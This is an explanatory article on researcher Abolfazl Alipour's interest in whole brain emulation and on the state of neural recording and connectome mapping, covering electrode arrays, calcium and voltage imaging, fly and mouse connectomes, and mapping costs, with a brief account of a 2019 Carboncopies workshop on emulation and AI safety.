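# Abolfazl Alipour on neural recording and connectomics as inputs to brain emulation

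## Who is Abolfazl Alipour, and what has Alipour said about brain emulation?

Abolfazl Alipour is a researcher in psychology and neuroscience who studied pharmacy in Shiraz, Iran, and then entered a double doctoral programme at Indiana University Bloomington. In 2019 Alipour was a board member of the Carboncopies Foundation, a volunteer-run nonprofit that works towards whole brain emulation. A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has built one for a human being. Building one would require a very large amount of information from a brain, obtained either by recording living, active neurons or by mapping the wiring of preserved tissue, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the wiring alone would be enough.

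### From a brain to a model of it

Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. They signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that run down a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think that long-term memories are stored largely in those changes.

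The human brain has roughly 83 billion neurons, and a neuron typically fires at most about 100 spikes a second, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *AI Safety*, the web page for a workshop that comes up again below. Multiply the two and the ceiling is about eight trillion spikes a second. (The real traffic is far lower, since most neurons are quiet most of the time.)

A modeller might have to capture more than spikes. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of the network in terms of ion concentrations, receptor density and patterns of phosphorylation (the chemical tagging by which cells switch proteins on and off). They treat an emulation as a mechanistic simulation, in which the computer works out each state of the brain from the previous one, using rules for how the parts interact. A chatbot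 trained on a dead person's letters might imitate that person rather well, but it would not be an emulation, because nothing inside it would correspond to what happened inside the person's head.

Much of the later discussion goes back to an Oxford technical report, *Whole Brain Emulation*, in which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) divided the job into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. They also ranked possible emulations by detail on eleven levels, from models of whole functional modules down to the quantum behaviour of molecules. The experts at the workshop behind the report mostly placed the necessary level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the cells' metabolism. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that the builders would not need to understand how a brain produces thought if they had enough low-level data about its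 parts and knew the rules by which neighbouring parts change one another.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the work differently, into three capabilities: recording neural activity, mapping the brain's structure, and building the model. The 2008 scheme had no separate step for recording from living tissue. The addition is important because neural activity has to be recorded as it happens, while a preserved brain can be scanned slowly.

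Expectations have also changed. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that a small animal's brain function could be re-created within several years, and that human emulation may be possible within our lifetime. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that emulations would be scientifically useful because researchers could alter them at will, unlike living brains, and they would have the biological realism that ordinary AI systems lack. The same essay calls human-scale emulation a monumental task and criticizes the scattering of the work across academic labs.

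### Training and research

Alipour's first doctorate was a Pharm.D., a professional pharmacy degree, from Shiraz University of Medical Sciences. Alipour's time in Indiana began in 2017, according to *Abolfazl Alipour, Pharm.D*, an entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of neuroscientists. The entry also lists three earlier papers, but Neurotree uses software to match papers to people and warns that some matches may be wrong.

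The 2013 paper, with Movahedi and Mehdizadeh, describes a speller, a device for typing by brain signal. Each letter or group of letters flickers at its own rate, and the visual areas of the brain respond with a rhythm at the rate of whatever the user is looking at, which lets a computer infer the choice. A 2016 paper concerns bistable motion, a display that viewers see move first one way and then another although nothing on the screen has changed. Such displays are popular in consciousness research because, if brain activity changes when the perceived direction does, the stimulus cannot be the cause. Alipour and co-workers studied theta-gamma coupling, in which the strength of a fast brain rhythm rises and falls with the phase of a slow one, as a possible channel of communication between groups of neurons. The third paper, from 2017, examined decision making in one well-trained eight-year-old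 chess player by quantitative EEG, the numerical analysis of voltages measured on the scalp. EEG records from outside the skull, so it picks up the summed activity of large numbers of neurons but no individual spikes.

In an undated profile for Indiana University's PAN Lab, Alipour describes building neural network models there and testing their predictions with large-scale in vitro recordings (from living tissue in a dish) in the Beggs Lab. The models were hierarchical echo state networks. In an echo state network, the designer sets the connections between artificial neurons at random and leaves them fixed, training only the connections that read out the result. Alipour wanted the networks to predict signals that unfold over space and time. The inspiration came from wiring patterns that seem to recur across the neocortex and from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts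 its own input and passes on mainly the errors.

*A computational examination of the two-streams hypothesis* (Alipour, Beggs and colleagues, 2021) examines the theory that the brain processes vision along two pathways, a ventral stream that identifies objects and a dorsal stream that guides movements such as reaching. In one version of the theory, the dorsal stream needs almost no memory, since a hand reaches for where the cup is now, while the ventral stream benefits from accumulating evidence over time. The team trained identical recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, either to recognise objects from any viewpoint or to judge orientation and size.

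In an LSTM, a type of network that learns what to keep and what to forget, object recognition needed the longer memory. It needed even more when parts of an object hid other parts, and when the experimenters grouped objects by visual similarity rather than by the meaning of their names. These results fit the theory, but they replicated only under some conditions when the team ran the same tasks on a version of the echo state network. Alipour and colleagues suggest that this is because the echo state network has a single memory setting for the whole network and fixed internal connections, so it cannot make fine adjustments.

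Their explanation is plausible. Still, the episode is a useful warning for anyone who hopes to emulate a brain, because their choice of model will also introduce assumptions that don't come from the data. The study tested whether a general account of visual function makes computational sense. It did not attempt emulation, and its artificial networks were not copies of anyone's brain.

Both Indiana profiles are undated, but they must be from 2017 or later if Neurotree's starting year is correct. The PAN Lab profile mentions echo state networks and the Beggs Lab. The 2021 paper used such networks and has Beggs as a co-author, so the profile probably dates from around that paper or the years just before it. The Newman Memory Lab profile mostly describes interests and hopes, which may mean it is earlier. A third undated page, *Abolfazl Alipour* in the researcher directory Loop, lists Alipour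 as a doctoral student and research assistant at Indiana. None of the three mentions a completed dissertation or a later post.

### Sentient machines, binding and criticality

Both Indiana profiles open with the questions of how neuronal activity gives rise to experience and how neurons represent information. Alipour asks them because the answers would let people build artificial systems that are sentient, meaning capable of experience. Alipour's professional goal is to "find principles that we need to know for building sentient ..." and to transfer information from biological brains into them.

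Neither profile uses the phrase "whole brain emulation", and the goal can be read in two ways, though Alipour may have meant both. On the stronger reading, the information is everything that makes someone a particular person, and transferring it is what people usually call mind uploading. On the weaker one, Alipour wants to learn the brain's codes and reuse them in a machine that doesn't copy any particular person. Alipour's seat on the Carboncopies board favours the stronger reading. The closing lines of the Newman Lab profile, *Abolfazl Alipour*, favour the weaker one, because there Alipour hopes to recreate the *mechanisms* of information coding and transfer in artificial substrates.

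Either way, Alipour puts the principles first, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom, in the Oxford roadmap, hoped to copy the brain first and understand it later, if at all.

In the Newman Lab profile, Alipour then suggests two ideas about what those principles might be. The first comes from a plan to study coding in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure essential for forming new memories. Alipour writes that "experience seems to be nothing more than binding of representations", and equates binding with the transfer of coded information. A representation here is a pattern of neural activity that stands for something, such as the redness of a ball or its roundness. Different groups of neurons respond to these two properties, yet a person sees one red ball, so something must bind the representations together. If experience is nothing more than this binding, a machine that transfers coded information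 in the right way would also have experiences, whatever it is made of.

"Nothing more" is hard to defend, because brains transfer plenty of coded information without any experience that their owners can report. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, who gave the two-streams theory its modern form, studied a patient with brain damage who could not say which way a slot was tilted but could post a card through it at the correct angle. Information about the tilt was reaching the patient's hand and combining with other information to steer it. Anyone defending the hypothesis would have to specify which kind of binding counts, and the profile does not specify this.

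Alipour presents the second idea more cautiously, as a hypothesis to investigate. The hypothesis is that consciousness is a state of matter that arises when ensembles of neurons undergo a critical phase transition. The physicist Max Tegmark had already used "Consciousness as a State of Matter" as the title of a paper. A phase transition is a change in the collective behaviour of many parts, like the one by which iron becomes magnetic as it cools. Neurons are at criticality when activity on average neither dies out nor grows as it spreads. If each spike triggers on average σ further spikes, 100 spikes become 100 × σⁿ after n steps. After twenty steps, that leaves about 12 spikes if σ is 0.9 and about 670 if σ is 1.1. At σ = 1 the network is critical, and a small disturbance can stay small or travel a long way.

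At Indiana, Alipour worked in the laboratory of John Beggs, who had reported with Dietmar Plenz in 2003 that rat cortex in a dish produces cascades of activity very near that boundary. This finding is a problem for the simple form of the hypothesis, because if a slice of cortex can be critical, then criticality cannot be sufficient for consciousness unless the slice is conscious. Criticality might still be necessary, or the relevant event might be the transition itself rather than the state. Researchers would have to measure activity as it unfolds to find out.

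### The Carboncopies workshops

The Carboncopies Foundation describes itself in its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), as a research and education nonprofit for the science and development of whole brain emulation. On March 16, 2019, it held an online workshop on emulation and AI safety. Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) lists the panelists as Randal Koene, the foundation's founder; Anders Sandberg of the Oxford roadmap; and three board members, Mallory Tackett, Alipour and Wiley himself. They discussed the day's presentations and took questions from a live audience.

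The Carboncopies Foundation had set four questions in advance: how a high-bandwidth link between a human brain and an advanced AI would affect the AI's safety, whether an emulation could improve itself at runaway speed, which findings from emulation research might bring about dangerous AI sooner, and whether a merger of humans and machines would make anyone safer.

The speakers did not agree on much. Koene asked whether emulation would help people keep pace with AI or hand enormous power to one uploaded bad actor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, doubted that emulation could keep humans competitive and compared the idea to helping horses keep up with cars. He also worried about emulations that give up part of their humanity for some other advantage. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought emulation was a terrible route to self-improving AI and preferred engineered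 systems.

The third question bears most directly on Alipour's programme. Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not assist AI very much. One reason, according to Wiley, is that an emulation depends less on understanding the brain's algorithms than on reproducing the low-level processes of its neurons. That reassurance holds only for people who follow the roadmap's copy-first approach. Someone trying to discover the principles of sentient machines is looking for the kind of insight that Koene, in his opening remarks, feared might leak into AI.

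Wiley's summary attributes no particular remark to Alipour, so it doesn't show whether anyone raised this with Alipour on the day. Alipour's own words on the panels are in the recordings and the transcript, which the foundation published separately.

The Carboncopies Foundation's list of past events shows that it then spent much of 2019 and 2020 on workshops to review and update the Oxford roadmap. The workshop closest to Alipour's interests took place on December 14, 2019. The foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* announced interviews and a panel on how to define and measure consciousness and how an emulated brain might generate it. A workshop in March 2020 covered personal identity, which the foundation's *What is Personal Identity and how can it Survive Mind Uploading* called the property that raises the most controversy. The sixth part of the series, in December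 2020, covered fitting and validating models for an individual patient. The announcements for December 2019 and March 2020 name no speakers, so Alipour may or may not have taken part. The foundation's *Meet Our Team* does not list Alipour among its current board members, staff or advisers.

Alipour has written little about the methods of emulation, only a few words about recording from tissue in a dish and some early papers that used brain signals. The profiles do not mention connectomes, the maps of a nervous system's neurons and synapses, and they contain no view on whether structural data from preserved tissue would be enough for an emulation without recordings of activity. Alipour's interest in coding, binding and criticality weakly suggests a leaning towards activity, since all three concern what neurons do over time. But doctoral students work with the equipment their laboratories have,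 and someone interested in what neurons do may still believe that their wiring determines it.

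## What can be recorded from a living brain, and what is missed?

Alipour's own recordings came from neurons in a dish. Alipour does not name the equipment, but the Beggs Lab's published work relies on a custom 512-electrode array, so Alipour probably used that array or a similar one.

### Tissue on an electrode array

A multielectrode array is a flat plate with many tiny electrodes. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Multielectrode-Array Recording Depicts Functional Network Differences*, Ito, Yeh and colleagues (2014) used one with electrodes 60 micrometres (0.06 millimetres) apart over an area of 0.9 by 1.9 millimetres. They cut slices 0.4 millimetres thick from the brains of week-old mice, kept them alive in an incubator for two to four weeks, then laid them on the array and recorded for an hour.

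When a neuron fires, charged atoms flow through its membrane, and the voltage in the fluid just outside dips. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre can detect this dip. In these recordings, a typical dip lasted about 0.3 milliseconds, and the system sampled every electrode 20,000 times a second, so it measured each dip about six times.

One electrode usually picks up several neurons, and one neuron often reaches several electrodes, so researchers have to work out which cell fired, a step called spike sorting. Ito and colleagues first marked every moment when the voltage crossed a threshold of eight standard deviations. For each event, they took the waveforms at that electrode and its six neighbours and reduced them to five numbers that captured most of the variation in shape. Spikes from the same neuron look alike, so they form a cluster in this five-dimensional space. The team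 used an algorithm to fit a set of bell-shaped distributions to the data and treated each one as a neuron. They then removed duplicates, any supposed neuron that fired again sooner than a real one can, and any with fewer than 100 spikes in the hour.

When two neighbouring cells fire almost together, their waveforms overlap and the spike-sorting software often sorts them badly, so the cells seem to avoid firing at the same time. Less often, the software assigns some of one neuron's spikes to the other, and the pair seems perfectly synchronised. For cells close to each other, Ito and colleagues replaced the data within one millisecond of zero delay with an average of the surrounding values. This is reasonable in a study of network statistics, but it removes information needed to work out exactly how two neighbours affect each other.

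The cortical slices yielded 315 neurons on average and the hippocampal slices 118. *Partial information decomposition reveals that synergistic neural integration is greater downstream*, a 2021 study that used the same array design, reports between 98 and 594 neurons from each of 25 cortical cultures, with a median of 310.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons. At that density, the tissue over the array would have held about 80,000 when freshly cut. Slices thin out and lose cells in culture, so the true number was lower, but the array must still have missed most of the neurons above it. Some were too far from an electrode, and the 100-spike rule excluded those that rarely fired.

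A slice also has no senses or body, and it gets no input from distant parts of the brain. Ito and colleagues saw no prominent theta rhythm (4 to 12 cycles a second) in their hippocampal slices, presumably because that rhythm depends on input from elsewhere. Cultured tissue also rewires itself. Hippocampal neurons grow abnormal branches, responses to excitatory input become exaggerated, and the layers of the cortex lose their order. Still, the cascades of activity that Beggs studied were seen first in cultures and only later in other preparations, so a culture can be a good guide to general principles. That may be all Alipour needed to test a network model's predictions. But a cultured slice from a week-old mouse provides little evidence of how that particular mouse would have behaved.

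The array records spike timing very well. When Ito and colleagues blurred their spike times by about 50 milliseconds, which they gave as the typical resolution of calcium imaging in large populations, most of the fast correlations between neurons vanished and the slower ones changed.

### Probes in living animals

Electrodes can also record from a living brain, but they have to be inserted into the tissue. High-density probes such as Neuropixels are silicon needles about as thin as a human hair, with hundreds of recording sites along the shaft. They record single spikes with millisecond precision, in deep regions as well as shallow ones. In 2008 the best recordings of this kind covered a few hundred neurons at once, and they now cover several thousand, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

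Some reported counts are much larger. One Allen Institute dataset contains over 200,000 units, where a unit is a cluster of sorted spikes that presumably came from one neuron. The units came from 81 mice, or about 2,500 per mouse, and the researchers used up to six probes in each animal.

Probes don't scale well because each one records only from the tissue right beside its shaft. Recording more neurons therefore requires more shafts, and each shaft displaces tissue and causes inflammation around it. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that significant coverage of a human brain would require an infeasible number of implants, and that the tissue's reaction would be prohibitive.

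### Calcium imaging

Imaging with light can record activity from many more cells without touching them. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. Researchers can engineer animals whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope.

Calcium imaging records the timing of spikes poorly. A spike is 100 to 1,000 times faster than the calcium signal that follows it, according to Wang, Sims and colleagues (2025) in *High-Speed Optical Microscopy for Neural Voltage Imaging*, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Calcium imaging also mostly misses the small voltage changes that don't lead to a spike. It cannot show inhibition, in which one neuron pushes another further from firing, so a neuron that others are keeping silent looks the same as an idle one.

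This method nevertheless holds the record for neuron count. In 2024 Manley and colleagues filmed up to a million neurons across the top of the mouse cortex, taking two images a second. At that rate, a neuron firing 20 times a second produces ten spikes between images.

Depth is the harder limit, because brain tissue scatters light. Ordinary fluorescence microscopy reaches about 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. Two-photon microscopy reaches 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres by using infrared light, which scatters less and excites the indicator only where two photons arrive almost simultaneously. Three-photon methods reach a little over one millimetre. A mouse brain is several millimetres deep. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it has nearly 70 million neurons, with about 8.6 million in the neocortex and 52 million in the cerebellum, so even a perfect recording of the whole neocortex would miss about seven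 in eight.

The larval zebrafish avoids much of this problem because it is transparent and its brain, with about 100,000 neurons, is only a quarter of a millimetre thick. In *ZAPBench* (2025), Lueckmann and colleagues used light-sheet microscopy on a six-day-old fish. Lasers lit one thin slice of the brain at a time from the side and the front, a camera photographed the slice, and the optics moved up 4 micrometres for the next one. A full pass took about a second. The recording covers more than 70,000 neurons over two hours, during which the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light with its head held still and its tail free.

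Some of the fish's neurons fire in bursts of 40 or 50 spikes a second, and one image a second is too slow to capture them. The fish's indicator was also in the nucleus of each cell, which makes the signal even slower. Zebrafish can also see the laser in this kind of microscope, which may interfere with the visual stimuli in an experiment. Two-photon microscopy uses light that the fish cannot see, but its best result is 52,000 neurons, also recorded about once a second.

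By September 2025, nobody had recorded 95 per cent of a brain's neurons individually. Zanichelli and colleagues used a threshold of more than 90 per cent and found that no recording in any organism had met it. Estimates for the best fish recordings range from 70 to 90 per cent. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives about 80 per cent for the larval zebrafish, 50 per cent for the worm *C. elegans* and 1 per cent for the fruit fly.

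Recording works less well in the worm than in the fish, even though the worm has only 300 neurons. Its body bends constantly, which makes individual cells hard to track, and the large recordings cover the 150 or so neurons in its head. The fly's brain is hard to image because it is full of fine, air-filled breathing tubes that scatter and distort light, and its cell bodies are unusually small. One team surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each measured spot was about 10 micrometres deep, while most central neurons have cell bodies only 2 to 6 micrometres across.

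A fish recording could pass the 90 per cent mark fairly soon, but at one image a second it would still miss nearly every individual spike.

### Voltage imaging

Voltage imaging is the obvious remedy for slow indicators. A dye or protein in the neuron's outer membrane changes its fluorescence with the voltage there, so the microscope registers spikes directly, along with inhibition and small voltage changes below the firing threshold. In principle, this provides the precision of an electrode across all the neurons a camera can image.

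In practice there isn't enough light. The rising phase of a spike takes about a quarter of a millisecond, so experimenters need at least 300 images a second and preferably 1,000. At 1,000 images a second, each image captures very few photons, and only those from the indicator in the thin membrane are useful. Turning up the laser helps, but it bleaches the indicator faster and heats the tissue.

Heating is a bigger problem for deeper recordings, which use two-photon microscopy. Wang and colleagues report that, for most voltage indicators, this method needs roughly 10,000 times as much average laser power per cell as ordinary one-photon microscopy to collect a similar number of photons. Experimenters must therefore choose between recording near the surface with little heating and recording deeper at the risk of damaging cells with heat.

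Fluorescence limits scanning speed as well. A single scanning beam must spend several nanoseconds at each point while the fluorescence fades, or neighbouring points will blur together. At 5 nanoseconds per point, the beam covers 200 million points a second. At 1,000 images a second, that leaves 200,000 points per image, or a grid of about 450 by 450. Splitting the laser into several beams avoids this limit but makes the instrument more complicated.

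In mouse cortex, Bai and colleagues recorded over 300 spiking neurons at 400 images a second for more than 20 minutes, in a disc of tissue 0.8 millimetres across and 0.18 millimetres thick. In larval zebrafish, a team imaged between 25,000 and 33,000 neurons, a quarter to a third of the brain, over 200 times a second. This is the closest anyone has come to spike-by-spike recording of a whole vertebrate brain, but the data come from one fish.

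Nearly all of this recording requires an animal with its head clamped. A miniature voltage microscope for mice exists, but it weighs 16.4 grams, and an adult male mouse weighs about 36 grams. The lightest head-mounted microscope for calcium imaging weighs less than half a gram.

Even a perfect voltage recording would miss the brain's chemical signals. Neurons also influence one another with neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can act for minutes or hours. The mouse brain contains a few hundred of them, but Zanichelli and colleagues list fluorescent sensors for only seven peptides or peptide families.

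### Why the recordings don't add up

Recording 5,000 neurons at once in a mouse would cover about 0.007 per cent of the 70 million neurons in its brain. The million-neuron calcium recording covers about 1.4 per cent, which Zanichelli and colleagues round to 1 per cent and Schons rounds to 2 per cent.

These percentages flatter the recordings, because an emulation has to reproduce how neurons affect one another, and that is a matter of pairs at the very least. If the recorded neurons were a random sample, a million of them would include both members of only 0.02 per cent of all pairs. With 5,000 neurons the share falls to about five pairs in a billion. (Real samples come from neighbouring cells, so they cover local pairs better than this and distant pairs worse.)

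Recording a different batch of 5,000 neurons each day would cover every neuron in the mouse once in 14,000 sessions. But neurons from different batches would never be recorded together, so nobody could check whether one tends to fire just after the other. Recording every pair together at least once would take at least 196 million sessions, or at least 4,900 with a million neurons at a time. Most pairs have no direct connection, and experimenters could use a wiring map to skip them, but the mouse would still be learning, ageing and changing mood throughout. The longest recordings of any animal cover at most a hundredth of its lifespan.

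Pooling data from several animals is faster, but the result describes a typical member of the species and averages away whatever makes one animal's brain different from another's. Pooling works fairly well in the worm, because every worm has nearly the same 300 neurons and researchers can identify each by name. In mice, no particular cell in one animal is the counterpart of a particular cell in another. In zebrafish, a first attempt to improve predictions of one fish's brain activity by training the model beforehand on two other fish failed. Zanichelli and colleagues rightly caution against reading much into this result, since two fish are very few.

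The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years since the 1950s, and faster since optical methods took over. Even at the older pace, recordings of a million neurons would grow to 70 million in about thirty years. That extrapolation assumes that light or electrodes will be able to reach the other neurons. Schons thinks that robust whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain individually.

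## What does a connectome show, and what does it leave out?

Because researchers can take years over preserved tissue, they have completed wiring maps of some animals whose neurons nobody has managed to record together.

The largest finished connectome is that of a male fruit fly, published in *Cell* in September 2026. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). It is a good worked example because *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for most of the steps.

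### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Researchers first have to stop the tissue from decaying. In a mouse, they pump fixative chemicals through the blood vessels as the animal dies, but a fly's brain is small enough to soak in the fixative. The researchers then stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope.

The images have to be extremely sharp because the thinnest axons (the output fibres of neurons) are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes resolve far finer detail, but only in a very thin layer, so researchers either cut the tissue into slices and photograph each one, or photograph the surface of a block, shave it and repeat.

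According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the fly team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and shaved each piece with a beam of ions between pictures. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side.

Software then aligns the images. If each image covers 20 nanometres of depth, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them, and a misalignment between any two consecutive images can lead the tracing into the wrong cell. Zanichelli and colleagues identify misalignment as a dominant cause of tracing errors, although the best methods now leave real misalignments in as few as 0.06 per cent of image pairs.

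The fly team then traced the neurons using flood-filling networks, which start from one pixel inside a cell and spread to the cell's other pixels. In early projects, people tracing by hand needed about 11 hours per neuron.

Another program detects the synapses. In the male fly it found 46 million output sites facing 312 million receiving sites. Its average precision was 0.82 and its average recall was 0.81, so about 18 in every 100 reported synapses were false, and it missed about 19 in every 100 real ones. These errors matter less where two neurons share dozens of synapses, but a connection based on only one or two detections may not exist.

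Finally, people proofread the result for splits, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it has joined two neurons into one. Merges are arguably worse, because they attribute all of one cell's connections to another. Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year.

Even this finished map is incomplete. The team assigned 94 per cent of the output sites to a proofread neuron but only 42 per cent of the receiving sites. Berg and colleagues could identify the neurons on both sides of only 40.1 per cent of the detected connections, or 125 million of the 312 million, which matches the total Januszewski and Jain report. If the software loses fine twigs more or less at random, the map should still show the relative strengths of the larger connections, but if it loses some kinds of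 twig more than others, a model built on the map would have the same bias.

### What researchers have mapped

The worm *C. elegans* was the first animal to have its connectome mapped, in 1986. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues cut worms into slices 50 nanometres thick and aligned thousands of printed micrographs by hand, according to *Neuroimaging*, an article in the journal *eLife*. The work cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. About ten complete worm connectomes now exist.

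The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, shows a female's brain with 139,255 neurons. Researchers cut the brain into 7,050 slices and took 21 million pictures, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly’s Brain*. Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain* gives the length of the wiring as 149.2 metres, in a brain about the size of a poppy seed.

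The male map adds the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye to the leg. It also lets them compare two adults. About 95 per cent of the brain's cells have counterparts in both sexes, and Januszewski and Jain expect researchers to begin to see how much the wiring in those shared parts varies between individuals. Anyone who wants to emulate a particular animal needs to know this to tell how much of a map describes the species and how much describes the individual.

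No one has mapped a vertebrate brain to the same standard. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but the fully proofread map was still in progress in September 2026.

The largest reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the whole. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that researchers cut it into 28,000 slices and mapped 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Software made nearly all of this map. By January 2025, people had proofread the axons of about 1,700 of its roughly 120,000 neurons.

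The human sample is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or one millionth of a brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread about a hundred. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, mention surprises in the sample such as axons tied in knots and pairs of neurons with much stronger connections than expected. Images of a whole human brain at 10 nanometres per voxel would fill at least 2 of the roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage that existed worldwide in 2025, but one compression method shrinks such images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing.

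### Swelling the tissue, or using X-rays

Expansion microscopy enlarges the specimen so that a light microscope can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. Researchers form a gel throughout the tissue, attach the tissue's proteins to it and add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the proteins apart. After a 16-fold expansion, a microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can resolve details that were originally about 16 nanometres across.

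A method called LICONN achieved roughly this in mouse cortex, with a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. After proofreading, its tracing was about as accurate as that of the best electron-microscope projects. LICONN also shows molecules, whereas an electron microscope produces only grey images. Its developers attached fluorescent labels to proteins that mark excitatory and inhibitory synapses.

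LICONN is slow on the ordinary microscope its developers used. They imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, and at that rate one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. One of the fastest electron microscopes, which split their beam into 91, would need about 80 years, but each can cost millions of dollars. Faster light microscopes exist, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that combining them with this kind of tissue preparation could match the electron microscopes' speed.

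Expansion also makes protein barcodes possible. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 marker proteins that fill the cell. Researchers stain for the proteins in batches, and two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is damaged. In mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with single-colour labelling. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its barcodes are more than 750 times as diverse as earlier multicolour labels.

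If each protein is either present or absent, 18 of them allow 262,144 combinations. Many of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share a barcode, so software would still need their positions and shapes to tell them apart. The viruses are a bigger problem, because the best ones injected into the blood reach only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. They also have to infect living neurons, so barcodes could not help with a human brain that had already been preserved.

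X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so researchers can image thick samples without fine slicing, then examine the same samples by other methods. One team used X-rays to resolve individual synapses, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, in frozen samples embedded in a radiation-resistant resin. But the work requires a synchrotron, which is a large particle accelerator with a long queue of users. The radiation also damages the sample. X-ray images of whole mouse brains show cells but not synapses.

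### The cost of a mouse connectome

In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, published a report on how to map a whole mouse brain. Asimov Press gives the report's estimates as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. For a brain of 70 million neurons, that is $3 to $4 per neuron for imaging and $100 to $300 per neuron for proofreading.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years, or just under three hours per neuron. That looks optimistic compared with the 40 hours that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the local axon of one pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex. But more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple.

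The dollar figure depends heavily on wages. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the same report, say only that proofreading could cost "upwards of $1 billion". They assume $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, and at that rate 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion. Wellcome's range works out to $35 to $105 an hour.

E11 Bio (2024) adds $400 million a year for two years of aligning and tracing. It says that proofreading makes up more than 95 per cent of the total cost, but the share calculated from its own figures is between 86 and 95 per cent. At any of these shares, cheaper microscopes alone would barely reduce the total.

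Automated proofreading could greatly reduce the human work needed. In 2025 Google researchers and their colleagues introduced PATHFINDER, which proposes many ways to join fragments of neurons and uses a second network to score how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. They reported that people using it could proofread up to 84 times as much tissue per hour as earlier estimates had assumed. Asimov Press gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, and cost $74 million at $10 an hour.

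This extrapolates from high-quality images of a small volume of cortex to an entire brain, where some images will be worse and some axons much longer. People also still have many errors to correct. *Probe-EM*, a tracing aid from July 2026, reduced manual proofreading time by a third, and *ContactCut*, from November 2026, is another attempt to fix false merges. Januszewski and Jain write that a fly brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

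Cost estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain have nevertheless fallen a long way. An Asimov Press essay describes a way to produce a map in about five years for $100 million, though it later puts the first map in the low hundreds of millions and further ones in the tens of millions. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne expect a cost nearer to $30 million in the near future and propose mapping five small mammals for $150 million. Payne leads E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched it, so both have a stake in the method. All these figures assume that techniques proven on tiny samples will work on a volume hundreds of times larger than any yet reconstructed. Asimov Press extrapolates to about $100 billion for the first map of a human brain.

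### What the images leave out

Even a perfect connectome would lack much of what a modeller needs. Jain and Lichtman, who both build connectomes, write that structure alone is not enough for simulation. They say the missing quantities include the strengths of synapses and the properties of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane.

Synaptic strength is probably the easiest of these to estimate. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the connections between pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses under an electron microscope. A synapse's strength rose linearly with its size, but the sample was small and covered one kind of connection. Size also does not show how a synapse will behave during a rapid burst of spikes, when some synapses strengthen and others run short of transmitter. Models of the fly brain have mostly used a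 cruder measure of strength, the number of synapses between two neurons.

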